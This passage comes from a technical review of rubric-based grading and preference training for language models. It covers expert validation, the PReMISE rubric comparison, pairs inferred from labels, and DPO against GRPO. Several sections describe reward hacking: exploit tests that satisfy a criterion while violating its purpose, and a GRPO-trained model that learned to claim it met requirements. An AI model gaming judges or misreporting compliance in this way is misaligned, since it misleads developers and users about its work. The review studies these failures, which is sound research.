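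Validity also depends on how the scores are used. Nagl points out in the review of legal grading that a judge model that always grades three points too high could pass a candidate who should fail, but the error would not change its rankings or the preference pairs built from them.

### Expert review of the criteria

The psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a simple measure of relevance in 1975. Each member of an expert panel decides whether a criterion is essential, and the content validity ratio is

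$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

where $N$ is the number of experts and $n_e$ is the number who call the criterion essential. The ratio is 1 if all of them do, 0 if half do, and −1 if none do. Suppose five doctors review the rubric for the sodium bicarbonate question. If all five call the safe dose essential, its ratio is 1. If only one of them thinks it essential to use the patient's weight and blood values, that criterion's ratio is −0.6.

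Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, also use the ratio to check weights, since criteria with higher ratios should carry more points. In 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics, criteria rated less essential tended to carry more points. But the panel was GPT-5.5 playing five experts, so the mistake could be in its ratings rather than in the rubrics' weights.

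They also measure the share of the score that an answer can keep after failing one essential criterion. On the four bicarbonate criteria described earlier, scores run from −1 to 13. An answer that fails only the safe-dose criterion scores 8, which is 64% of the way up that range.

A panel that votes on existing criteria won't notice a missing one. To find gaps, the experts can list what a good answer should achieve before they see the rubric, then check that each aim has a criterion. Developers can also compare rubric scores with the choices of a judge model that has no rubric.

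Measures of relevance can also mislead. Aich and colleagues deliberately damaged 60 rubrics in several ways to make 720 faulty versions. When they merged separate criteria into one, a measure of average relevance went up, although merged criteria are harder to judge. A simple statistical program that used 17 such measures identified the type of damage 75.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for a language model that read the rubrics. However, only the program could compare each damaged rubric with the original, which gave it an advantage.

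Experts may not agree on what belongs in a rubric. For *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of language models in second-language teaching, 221 practitioners from 45 countries reviewed 474 items, with about three ratings per item. Krippendorff's alpha did not show strong agreement. Having few ratings per item, which the researchers point to as an explanation, makes alpha less precise but doesn't lower it on average. Either the practitioners disagreed about many items, or they gave nearly all items the same rating, which also lowers alpha.

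### Comparing scores with an outside standard

If a medical rubric measures good medical advice, experienced doctors should do well on it. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 yes/no criteria. Physicians from leading hospitals answered 285 of the cases, and other physicians graded their answers. On average, the answers met only 10.19 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. Eleven language models, graded by GPT-5.1, met between 39.6% and 52.1%.

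The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable because different graders produced them. If the gap is real, the models may have given better advice, or the rubrics may favor answers that spell everything out. Some criteria concern citing evidence and communicating well, and a doctor may give sound advice without citing a guideline. Zheng and colleagues use the doctors' average as a threshold, so a model's answer earns credit only if it meets at least 10 criteria, but the same average could also indicate a problem with the rubrics. Other physicians could test this by comparing the doctors' and models' answers side by side without knowing who wrote them.

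More often, the outside standard is a set of expert grades, which also contain errors. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, compared with 0.96 for the mean of all 17. The formula for how averaging ratings affects reliability predicts almost exactly this increase.

A rubric will look worse when a study compares it with one professor's grades instead of a panel's average, because one professor's grades are less reliable. Even if the rubric's scores perfectly captured what the professors' grades had in common, their expected correlation with the grades would be the square root of the grades' reliability, which is about 0.76 for one professor and 0.98 for the mean of 17.

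The same calculation applies to the German study, in which a judge model using ten general criteria and a reference solution reached a correlation of 0.76 with human grades. Those grades were the mean of three graders, and a single grader had a reliability of 0.63. The mean of three should have a reliability of about 0.84, so error-free scores would correlate with it at about 0.91, which means the judge still had room to improve.

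Averaging removes only the errors that graders don't share. According to Nagl, law grades rise with the length of the answer, legible handwriting and legal jargon. Longer answers may often be better, but handwriting has nothing to do with legal skill. If all 17 professors favour neat writing, their average grade will be as biased towards it as a single professor's grade.

Shared criteria alone did not make law marking consistent, so graders may need moderation as well, in which they compare their marks on the same scripts and settle differences. Exam boards also give graders common scripts to practise on, mix in scripts with known scores to catch anyone becoming stricter or more lenient, and have two people grade independently. Independence matters because graders who have seen someone else's mark tend to move towards it. A researcher who tests a rubric against unmoderated grades may mistake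 the graders' inconsistency for a flaw in the rubric.

### Building in a known difference

A developer can also create answers whose order is known in advance and check whether the rubric scores match that order. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) describes a test with five versions of the same language model, each instructed to behave in a known way. The rubric should rank the five as predicted. The researchers added this test because agreement between judges can't reveal a bias the judges share.

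Nagl recommends similar checks for legal grading. An empty answer, an answer to a different question and a copy of the facts should all score close to zero. The grader should then receive altered versions of a real answer:

| Change to the answer | Expected effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Add padding | No increase |
| Reword it without changing the argument | None |
| Replace its argument with another defensible one | It keeps the credit |
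| Remove a decisive reason | It loses the credit |
| Cite an invented authority | No increase |

These checks take little work, and a failure shows what needs fixing, but they cover only the changes that somebody thought to try. Nagl found no automatic grader of legal answers that anyone had tested on defensible alternative arguments, although examination law protects such answers.

### When experts disagree about quality

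Each kind of test assumes that somebody already knows what a good answer is. Of the two teachers who disagree about maths feedback, one wants a hint and the other wants the pupil to find the next step alone. If a panel of teachers splits the same way, the criterion "suggests a next step" gets a ratio of 0. If the outside standard is teachers' choices, the result depends on which teachers take part. In a test with built-in differences, the developer has to decide beforehand whether the message with the hint is better. Yang and colleagues faced this problem when they used prompts to create three levels of legal work.

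A researcher could seek a more objective test by measuring whether pupils solve the next question after reading the feedback, but choosing when to measure would mean taking a side in the teachers' argument. Hints may help most with the next question, while independent work may help more a month later.

Using the majority view as the standard can also hide a reasonable minority view. Nagl describes a study of the Thai bar exam in which three examiners graded essays under a regulation that left some points open. On those points, 22 of 26 judge models gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's reading, which was also defensible. Researchers who accept only the majority's grade would count this as a success. Nagl suggests accepting a set of grades when more than one is defensible.

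Combining tests still helps because they rely on different assumptions. Many criteria are also undisputed. For example, no teacher would defend telling a pupil that a 20% discount followed by a 10% discount makes 30% off, so a developer can firmly test the criterion on false statements and report the disputed criteria separately.

### PReMISE: six rubric sources and four kinds of test

Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, ran several such tests on the same rubrics. They studied general rubrics for use across many prompts, and tested each one together with the judge models that apply it. Their tests fall along four axes:

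- **Structure.** Three judge models decide whether each criterion tests one thing, is free of contradictions, can be judged from the response, is concrete, and has clear limits.
- **Reliability.** The tests measure whether different judges agree, whether one judge repeats its verdicts, and whether rewording a criterion changes the scores.
- **Preference fit.** The main test is how often a judge with the rubric picks the answer that a dataset marks as preferred. Others measure how many prompts the criteria apply to and how far they overlap.
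- **Resistance to exploitation.** One model tries to earn a high score on a criterion while violating its purpose. The exploit rate is the share of attempts that score at least 7 out of 10 and that a separate model confirms as violations.

The rubrics came from six automatic methods. Inverse CAI, Auto-Rubric, AutoRule, CritiQ and PReMISE itself infer criteria from preference pairs, while AgentEval starts from a description of the task. Roy and colleagues ran each method on four datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer3 and Arena-Expert-5K. The table gives averages over the datasets, with agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

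| Source | Structure (out of 5) | Agreement between judges | Accuracy on preferences | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 3.44 | 0.558 | 67.5% | 51.7% |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.319 | 68.7% | 29.7% |
| AutoRule | 2.12 | 0.513 | 68.2% | 50.2% |
| CritiQ | 4.40 | 0.358 | 68.1% | 43.9% |
| AgentEval | 3.38 | 0.582 | 68.2% | 33.0% |
| PReMISE, before repairs | 4.21 | 0.531 | 65.0% | 46.4% |

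No source scored best on every measure. Auto-Rubric was the most accurate and the hardest to exploit, but judges agreed least about its criteria. Judges agreed most about AgentEval's criteria, and CritiQ had the best structure.

High agreement between judges also didn't mean that a rubric was hard to exploit. On HH-RLHF, agreement was nearly the same for AgentEval's rubric (0.811) and Inverse CAI's (0.805), but the exploit rate was 29.5% for AgentEval's and 68.7% for Inverse CAI's.

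A rubric can have a low exploit rate because its criteria are too narrow or too general. Auto-Rubric's criteria are so narrow that each applies to only about 3% of UltraFeedback prompts on average. AgentEval's are so general that almost any response could count as meeting them, which makes violations hard to identify. Roy and colleagues think this explains why both had lower exploit rates than their own, more specific criteria. The exploit rate is therefore most informative for comparing versions of the same rubric.

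### Repairing the rubrics

Roy and colleagues then tried two ways of improving the PReMISE rubrics. One keeps a criterion only if preferred answers usually score higher on it than rejected ones. This removes criteria such as brevity, on which many pairs differ but the rejected answer scores higher about as often as the preferred one.

The other one rewrites criteria that have given high scores to bad responses. For example, "Score 1–5 based on factual accuracy" gains a rule that caps the score at 2 if the response contains any verifiably false claim. This cap works like a softer gate. A rewritten criterion replaces the old one only if the exploit rate falls in a trial on separate data. The stricter version of the method also requires that agreement between judges not fall in that trial.

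| Version of the PReMISE rubric | Accuracy on preferences | Exploit rate | Agreement between judges | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.0% | 46.4% | 0.531 | 4.21 |
| Criteria selected by preference | 68.6% | 43.2% | 0.499 | 3.83 |
| Rewritten, with agreement protected | 64.9% | 36.0% | 0.519 | 4.39 |
| Rewritten without that limit | 64.8% | 29.9% | 0.488 | 4.45 |

Each repair improved what it targeted. Selection raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6% but somewhat reduced agreement and structure. Rewriting lowered the exploit rate from 46.4% to 36.0% but left accuracy almost unchanged, so a rubric can become harder to exploit without predicting preferences any better.

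The gain in accuracy is less impressive when compared with judges that had no rubric. Roy and colleagues tested three judge models with two prompt formats each. In one of these six settings, the judge often failed to give a usable answer without a rubric. Across the other five, judges averaged 68.7% accuracy with no rubric and 68.5% with the selected criteria. The original rubric had made the judges less accurate, and selecting criteria only brought them back to about the accuracy they had without one.

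Most of the improvement also came from one dataset. Averaged over the six settings, accuracy rose by about 10.5 points on UltraFeedback and by about 1.4 points on the other three. UltraFeedback's labels came from a language model, so the improvement in predicting human choices was small.

The exploit rates depend on the model that confirms violations. Three people checked 42 high-scoring responses, and a majority of them confirmed violations in 16 of the 22 responses that the model had flagged. They also found violations in 3 responses that the model had missed. Roy and colleagues call their exploit rate a lower bound because a stronger attacker might find more weaknesses, but the six false alarms suggest that it could also be too high. The researchers did not train a model on any of these rubrics.

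### Inferring criteria from preference pairs

Most methods in that comparison reverse the usual process. They start with pairs that raters have already labelled and look for criteria that would explain the labels. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, do this separately for each pair:

1. A language model assesses both answers on the qualities that matter for the prompt, quoting the passages that support its assessment.
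2. Another model writes a short rubric that explains why the preferred answer won.
3. A judge compares the two answers again using only that rubric.
4. The program keeps the rubric if the judge chooses the answer that the raters preferred, and discards it otherwise.

The researchers use the remaining rubrics to train a model to write criteria for new pairs. They aim for short rubrics because longer ones contain a lot of repetition. When they randomly removed a few criteria from an existing set of rubrics and retrained a reward model, its accuracy changed by at most 0.42 percentage points.

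Step 4 makes the process circular. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of feedback messages and always choose the longer one. The longer message is correct in 60 pairs, but in the other 40 it contains a false figure and the shorter one is correct. A rubric that rewards detail reproduces all 100 labels. A rubric that penalises false statements reproduces only 60, so the program discards it, even though the raters were wrong in the 40 pairs where it disagrees with them.

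Testing on held-out pairs wouldn't reveal the problem if the same raters had labelled them, because length would predict those labels too. The developer needs evidence from outside the dataset. A teacher could check the figures in each message, or the developer could pad the correct messages and see whether their scores rise.

Selecting raters can bias the labels. Lv and colleagues admitted experts to their deep-research project only if they matched at least 80% of a set of reference labels. This excludes careless raters, but also careful ones whose standards differ from those behind the reference labels. The researchers also did not set weights for the different qualities, because they wanted to capture how people trade them off. A rubric inferred from such labels includes those trade-offs, whether or not they are good.

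*C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) makes the circularity explicit by calling a rubric "helpful" if it moves a judge towards the existing label and "misleading" if it moves the judge away. On 300 difficult pairs, one judge was right 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with high-quality rubrics and 49.3% with low-quality ones. A bad rubric can clearly make a judge less accurate. But GPT-5 had rated the rubrics partly on how well they distinguished the preferred answer from the rejected one, so the high-quality rubrics were bound to favour the right answer more often.

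An inferred rubric doesn't have to reproduce every bias in its source, because the model that writes the criteria also draws on what it learned elsewhere. The hard part of RM-Bench, a test of reward models, pairs a correct but plain answer with a more polished wrong one. A judge using rubrics from Liu, Yan and colleagues' method chose correctly in 81.1% of cases, compared with 44.8% to 54.3% for five conventional reward models, so the rubrics evidently did more than reward polish. But a reward model of similar size that writes out its reasoning without rubrics scored 76.1%, so the rubrics may account for only part of the advantage. The test also can't reveal a bias that its own labels share with the training data.

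One practical advantage of inferred criteria over a reward model is that a person can read them. Among the 20 that Roy and colleagues inferred from HH-RLHF, one rewards responses that resolve a query "without challenging" its premise, and another rewards responses that refute false claims. Raters may well have rewarded each kind of response in different conversations. The two criteria conflict on the boric acid question because the "immulcifiers" in its premise don't exist. A chemist who reads the list can decide which criterion should apply.

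## How well do models trained on rubric-derived pairs perform?

Researchers usually report the effect of training as a win rate or a benchmark score, and what that number means depends on who did the judging. The gains in the maths-feedback study were hard to interpret because GPT-4 supplied both the labels and the final scores, and some other projects have the same weakness. Blind comparisons by experts and tests that a program can mark are better evidence.

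### One judge for the labels and the final verdict

The largest reported gain is in counselling. In *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) built PsyCoPref, a dataset of replies to 26,483 messages describing personal problems. They wrote seven principles for these replies with experts in social work and psychiatry. A reply should show empathy, fit the client's situation, be clear and concise, and avoid harmful language. It should also help clients explore their feelings, support their confidence in their own decisions, and suit their stage of change, since someone still unsure about changing needs different help from someone trying not to relapse.

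Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 20, replied to each message. GPT-4o scored every reply from 1 to 5 on each of seven principles, and a program averaged the scores. The program kept pairs of replies whose averages differed by at least 1 point, which gave 34,329 training pairs.

Two psychotherapists judged a sample of 200 pairs. They agreed with each other on 87% of the pairs. One agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 92%, and the other on 85%. But these were fairly easy comparisons, because the minimum gap had already removed the close pairs. Close pairs were common. Even though the program compared only the best and worst of the four replies for the test set, 29% of messages had no pair with a large enough gap.

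Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 models in two ways. The first was DPO on the PsyCoPref pairs. The second used a reward model trained on the same pairs. In each round, the language model wrote eight new replies to each message, the reward model picked the best and worst, and DPO trained the language model on that pair. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' replies with its own, using the seven principles. The table gives win rates for the 8-billion-parameter model.

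| Training | No length limit | Replies about as long as GPT-4o's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| DPO on the PsyCoPref pairs | 72.9% | 49.3% |
| DPO in rounds, with fresh pairs | 87.0% | 77.0% |

With the length limit, the model trained on the original pairs no longer beat GPT-4o. It lost 24 percentage points, compared with 11 for the untrained model and 10 for the model trained in rounds. Much of its apparent advantage therefore came from longer replies, even though concision is one of the seven principles.

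GPT-4o supplied both the preference labels and these verdicts. The reward models learned its preferences closely, matching its labels on about 98% of test pairs, more often than either therapist had in the earlier sample. The test pairs were probably easier than those in that sample, but the reward models may also have learned patterns in GPT-4o's labels that are unrelated to good counselling.

The therapists provide more independent evidence. They compared 200 pairs of finished replies in shuffled order and clearly preferred the trained model overall, with and without the length limit. Their verdicts matched GPT-4o's in 82.5% of cases, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that GPT-4o is a reliable judge. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both usually favoured the trained model. If each had independently chosen it in 82% of comparisons, they would have matched 70% of the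 time.

A reply can also satisfy the principles but leave out something important. One test message came from a person who had become afraid that others were poisoning them and suspected that the cause was more than anxiety. The trained model's reply acknowledged the fear at length, asked about other symptoms and offered to work on ways to manage the fear. The researchers present this reply as better than GPT-4o's more general one, but neither suggested a psychiatric assessment, and none of the seven principles explicitly requires one. No clients took part in the study, and the researchers recommend the model only for drafting replies that a therapist reviews.

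### Experts judging by their own standards

Expert labels avoid dependence on a judge model, but they cost much more. For *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) worked for about a year with seven experts in Islamic ethics, theology and law. The experts judged answers by written principles instead of adding up points. For example, an answer should be accurate, use concepts from Islamic traditions where relevant, and distinguish settled positions from disputed ones.

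The experts asked three language models questions and rated each answer great, acceptable or unacceptable. They kept a question only if at least one answer was unacceptable, and then wrote, edited or approved a good answer to it. The program paired unacceptable answers with these good answers and with models' acceptable answers to the same question. This produced 5,386 pairs, and the preferred answer was expert-authored in 91% of them.

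The researchers trained three versions of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. The baseline used only general training data. The second version added 2,782 good answers to imitate, and the third added both those answers and the pairs. Three senior scholars compared the models' answers to 150 new questions without knowing which model had written which.

| Models compared | First better | Second better | Tie | Both fail | Fleiss' kappa |
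|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline and demonstrations | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% | 0.183 |
| Baseline and demonstrations plus pairs | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% | 0.151 |
| Demonstrations and demonstrations plus pairs | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% | 0.036 |

The demonstrations clearly helped. Adding the pairs brought a further gain, with 57% of the judgments that had a clear winner favouring the model trained with pairs. This gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.166), but the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. If the true rate were 57%, a study would need about 290 questions with a clear winner to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and this one had 150 questions in total.

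The scholars also disagreed a great deal about individual answers. Kappa was 0.142 across all three comparisons and only 0.036, barely better than chance, for the one that tests the pairs. In that comparison, one scholar chose "both fail" 29% of the time and another less than 1%. The first scholar saw practically no difference between the two models, while the other two leaned towards the one trained with pairs.

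The pairs may have added so little for several reasons. They made up less than 3% of the preference data in that stage of training. They also came from the same questions as the demonstrations and probably reused many of the same good answers, so the main new information was in the rejected answers. Many of those came from other models, whose mistakes may differ from this model's own. The researchers didn't train a version with the pairs but without the demonstrations, so the study can't show what the pairs would do alone.

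The weakest part of the study is its choice of judges, the three scholars who had led the teams that wrote the principles and the training answers. Their verdicts show whether the models moved towards the principles as these scholars understand them, which was the project's aim, but other scholars might judge differently. Length also complicates the results, because longer answers tended to win, and answers from the model trained on demonstrations averaged 340 words, compared with 152 for the baseline. Sencar and colleagues point out that following the principles means giving context, which takes more words. Answers from the two models trained on expert data averaged almost the same length, so length is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

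### Preferences collected during ordinary marking

Pairs helped more in a project where experts produced them by correcting suggested feedback for their own students. For *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech (2025) worked with teaching assistants on a university probability course. For each piece of student work, a teaching assistant saw two suggested comments, usually one from GPT-4o and one from a Llama 3.1 model that the researchers retrained after each assignment. The assistant could send one, edit one or write a new comment.

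If the assistant sent a suggestion unchanged, that suggestion was marked as preferred over the other one. If the assistant edited a suggestion or wrote something new, the resulting text was marked as preferred over both suggestions, which gave two pairs. An assignment produced about 1,400 training examples on average. The pairs came from direct comparisons, not from scores on written criteria, so the project shows what developers can achieve without a rubric.

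Ten current or former members of the course staff compared comments blind. They preferred the DPO model's comments in 56.8% of cases and GPT-4o's in 40.2%, and rejected both in the rest. They also rated the comments' insight from 1 to 5. The DPO model averaged 3.13, compared with 2.79 for GPT-4o and 2.82 for an earlier model that had only learned to imitate past comments.

Here DPO improved on imitation, a result that Sencar and colleagues couldn't establish. The improvement may have come from using many rejected comments written by the model in training, so that the pairs corrected its own mistakes. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of DPO, though, because the DPO model had also learned from newer assignments.

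Woodrow and colleagues then had GPT-4o score comments on four of the five criteria from the maths-feedback study. Those criteria were not used to label the pairs, so this was a fairly independent check. The DPO model scored 0.724, the assistants 0.682 and GPT-4o 0.664. But the DPO model suggested an improvement in only 16% of its comments, half as often as the assistants did.

Although the model's comments scored higher than the assistants', the assistants often chose to write their own. They did so 49%, 69% and 59% of the time on the three assignments after DPO began, excluding one with technical faults. They chose the DPO model's comments more often than GPT-4o's on all three, though one difference was small (16.3% to 14.8%). Only one assistant marked each problem, so these figures partly reflect individual taste. The study covered one course and didn't measure whether students learned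 more.

### Tests with fixed requirements or known answers

Benchmarks let researchers compare many ways of labelling pairs without asking experts to read every answer. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* tests the checklist method described earlier, which keeps pairs with a large difference on at least one item, on five benchmarks. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO and changed only the source of the labels.

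| Source of labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Judge with checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Same judge without checklists | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |

IFEval uses programs to check requirements such as word count. InFoBench measures the share of a request's requirements that answers meet, and the FollowBench figure is the share of answers that meet all of them. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, a judge model compares each answer with one from a reference model.

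Checklists improved all five scores, with the largest gains on InFoBench (6.0 points), FollowBench (3.9) and Arena-Hard (3.3). When the same 72-billion-parameter judge labelled pairs without checklists (third row), every score fell below that of the untrained model, so the benefit came from the criteria and not just from the larger judge. Training the model to copy the larger model's answers lowered the Arena-Hard score from 51.3 to 32.6.

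Gains were smaller on benchmarks scored by programs. The IFEval score rose by only 1.3 points, and its strictest version, which requires an answer to meet every requirement exactly as written, went from 72.5 to 72.6. InFoBench had the largest gain, but it scores answers requirement by requirement, much as the training did. On AlpacaEval, pairs from the Skywork reward model worked far better than pairs from checklists.

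Skywork also predicts which answer people prefer much better than checklist scores do. On the safety part of RewardBench, it chose correctly 93.0% of the time, compared with 71.4% for checklist scores. Yet training on Skywork's pairs lowered the IFEval and FollowBench scores, so a labeller that matches human preferences more often doesn't always produce better training pairs. Checklists are also too inaccurate on safety to rely on for safety training, which the researchers didn't design them for.

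Yu and colleagues trained the same model on two sets of preference pairs and tested it on image questions with known answers. Both sets came from the model's own answers to questions about diagrams, charts and science problems. One set used rubric scores, with essential criteria as a gate, and the other used a coarser signal based on the outcome. Before this training, the model averaged 81.1 on the three tests. Rubric-derived pairs raised the average to 82.7, while outcome-based pairs lowered it to 75.8.

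A likely explanation is that an answer can reach the right result after misreading the image, and an outcome label rewards the misreading too, though the study doesn't test this directly. Most of the difference between the two methods arose because training on outcome-based pairs made the model worse. The other method improved on the untrained model by only 1.6 points.

### Using the rubric score as the reward

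A developer who already has rubric scores can also train on them directly. The most common method in this literature is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge scores each one with the rubric, and the program compares each score with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average score and $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores, which measures their spread. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those with a negative $A_i$ less probable, in proportion to the size of $A_i$. The model then writes new answers and the process repeats.

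If four answers score 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, their average is 0.65 and $s$ is about 0.26, so the values of $A$ are 1.35, 0.58, −0.96 and −0.96. All four answers affect training, whereas a rule that pairs the best with the worst would ignore the answer that scored 0.8.

However, GRPO doesn't necessarily preserve the absolute size of a difference. Scores of 0.62, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.59 give the same values of $A$, because the formula divides by the spread. A developer building pairs can exclude such close answers by requiring a minimum gap in score. The usual form of GRPO has no such rule, so small errors by the judge can have a large effect when answers are similar.

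Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO with rubric scores to train Qwen2.5-7B. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. In one set of runs, they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
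| Model-written rubric, drafted without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, drafted from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A model that only imitated expert answers scored 20.4%. Models trained with physicians' rubrics did about as well as those trained with the best model-written rubrics, even though the final test also used physicians' rubrics.

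Physicians wrote the test criteria, but GPT-4o-mini applied them and had also applied the criteria in training, so some of the gain may come from learning what this judge accepts. For a more independent check, the researchers trained another model on science questions and tested it on GPQA-Diamond, which has multiple-choice science questions with fixed answers. Compared with using rubric-free ratings as the reward, the relative gain was up to 7% in accuracy on GPQA-Diamond and up to 31% on HealthBench. A 7% relative gain would raise a score of 35% to about 37.5%. The two tests cover different subjects, but the smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is what one would expect if part of the HealthBench gain depended on the judge or the format.

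In Gunjal and colleagues' most successful version, GPT-4o-mini read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating from 1 to 10, instead of judging each criterion separately and having a program add up the results. This avoids fixed weights, but a developer can no longer see which criterion raised or lowered a score. The results support the use of rubrics, but because no model was trained on preference pairs, they don't show whether direct rewards work better than pairs.

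### Pairs and direct rewards compared

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* makes that comparison and introduces ReVeR, a judging system in which one model writes a rubric from the prompt alone and another scores each answer separately. The judge can run a short program to check requirements such as word counts. In one example, a user asked for a reply with at least 15 letter p's, and one answer had 16 while the other had 13. ReVeR counted the letters and chose the correct answer every time. An otherwise similar system that only read the answers chose the wrong one every time.

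The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with two versions of ReVeR. In the first, the rubric writer had learned by imitating a stronger model. In the second, it had also been rewarded for rubrics that led the judge to the preferred answer. The researchers also trained the model with two older systems, Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM, which use rubrics to compare answers side by side. For DPO, each system picked the best and worst of eight answers. For GRPO, each system supplied rewards for new answers the model wrote during training.

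Three of the tests (IFEval, IFBench and MulDimIF) check whether answers meet stated constraints. A judge model scores the fourth, Arena-Hard. The table shows the average result for each kind of test.

| Source of the reward | Constraint tests: DPO | Constraint tests: GRPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | Arena-Hard: GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReVeR, first version | 59.0 | 57.9 | 54.5 | 52.5 |
| ReVeR, second version | 58.4 | 58.1 | 54.3 | 55.3 |
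| Rubric-RM | 56.1 | 55.1 | 52.4 | 55.0 |
| Rubric-ARM | 56.2 | 49.5 | 53.5 | 58.8 |

Before training, the model scored 54.1 on the constraint tests and 53.0 on Arena-Hard.

DPO did at least slightly better than GRPO on the constraint tests with all four systems, but GRPO did better on Arena-Hard with three of the four. Most of the differences are small, and the researchers trained each model only once, so the results don't establish that pairs are better. They show that turning rubric scores into pairs doesn't have to reduce performance much, even though it discards most of the information in the scores.

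Rubric-ARM is the exception. With GRPO, it raised the Arena-Hard score by almost 6 points, to the highest of the eight models, but lowered the constraint score by almost 5, partly because the model had learned to state that its answers met the requirements. With DPO, the same system produced a small gain on both. DPO used a fixed set of answers from the starting model, which gave the model less opportunity to discover and repeat behavior that the judge scored too highly.

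Greater accuracy at picking preferred answers didn't consistently lead to better training results. Rubric-ARM averaged 66.3% on tests of this ability and Rubric-RM averaged 63.9%, but GRPO training with Rubric-RM produced the better model on the constraint tests. The second version of ReVeR was also more accurate than the first (69.1% versus 68.1%), but it didn't give consistently better results in training.

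Pairs also let a developer finish the judging before training starts, inspect the labels and remove doubtful ones. With GRPO, the judge has to score new answers throughout training, and a fault in the rubric can affect many updates before anyone notices. But fixed pairs become less relevant as the model stops making the mistakes they contain.

Building new pairs at intervals is a compromise. It raised the PsyCoPref model's win rate from 72.9% to 87.0%, although GPT-4o was the judge. Yu and colleagues got a smaller gain, from 59.3 to 61.0 on their own test, by splitting their pairs across three successive rounds of DPO. The ReVeR experiments compared GRPO only with a single round of DPO. A comparison with several rounds would show whether the benefit of online training comes from the direct rewards or from using the model's latest answers.

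## Why does a trained model's preference depart from the written criteria?

A trained model can prefer answers that the rubric's author would reject. The label on a pair doesn't record which criterion decided it, so the model may learn to favor a feature that the winning answers only happen to share. The rubric may also leave out something important, or the judge may misread a criterion. Training then makes these errors worse, because the model produces more of whatever scored well.

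### The label hides the reason for winning

The pairs of maths-feedback messages in this table are invented examples. The messages in each pair differ on one criterion and in length.

| Pair | Criterion that only the winner meets | Longer message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Winner |
| 2 | Suggestion | Winner |
| 3 | Diagnosis | Winner |
| 4 | Suggestion | Winner |
| 5 | Encouragement | Winner |
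| 6 | Correct | Loser |

Suppose a simple reward model scores each message by adding a weight for every criterion it meets and another weight if it is the longer message in its pair. All weights start at zero, so each message starts with a 50% chance of winning. In the first update under the Bradley-Terry loss, each pair raises the weight of any feature that only the winner has and lowers the weight of any feature that only the loser has, by one step of equal size. The longer message wins five pairs and loses one, so the weight for length rises by four steps. The weights for correctness and suggestion rise by two steps each, and those for diagnosis and encouragement by one each. After this update, length has twice the weight of correctness, even though it isn't in the rubric.

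Further training helps, because the model can rank pair 6 correctly only by giving correctness more weight than length. After very long training, the weights approach a ratio of 7 for correctness, 3 for each of the other criteria and 2 for length. The model then ranks all six pairs correctly but still prefers the longer of two messages that meet the same criteria.

Real preference data contain similar shortcuts, though not always the same ones. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examined DPO pairs whose two answers came from different models. Length easily distinguished winners from losers in pairs from the Qwen and Gemma families but not in pairs from Olmo 2 models, so the researchers looked at formatting such as bold type. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2, a newer version of the reward-model test, for surface features that predict the label. In the part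 on staying focused on the question, length and formatting mostly marked the rejected answers. In the part on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate features predicted the label.

Models trained on preferences pick up features such as structure and wordiness. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) edited answers to strengthen one feature while keeping the rest of the content. Preference models chose the version with more structure, such as lists, 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. The tested features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's, so people slightly disliked what the models rewarded.

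### What the rubric leaves out

Much of the evidence on the other causes comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). Reward hacking means raising the training score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. The researchers used rubric scores directly as rewards, with GRPO, rather than training on preference pairs.

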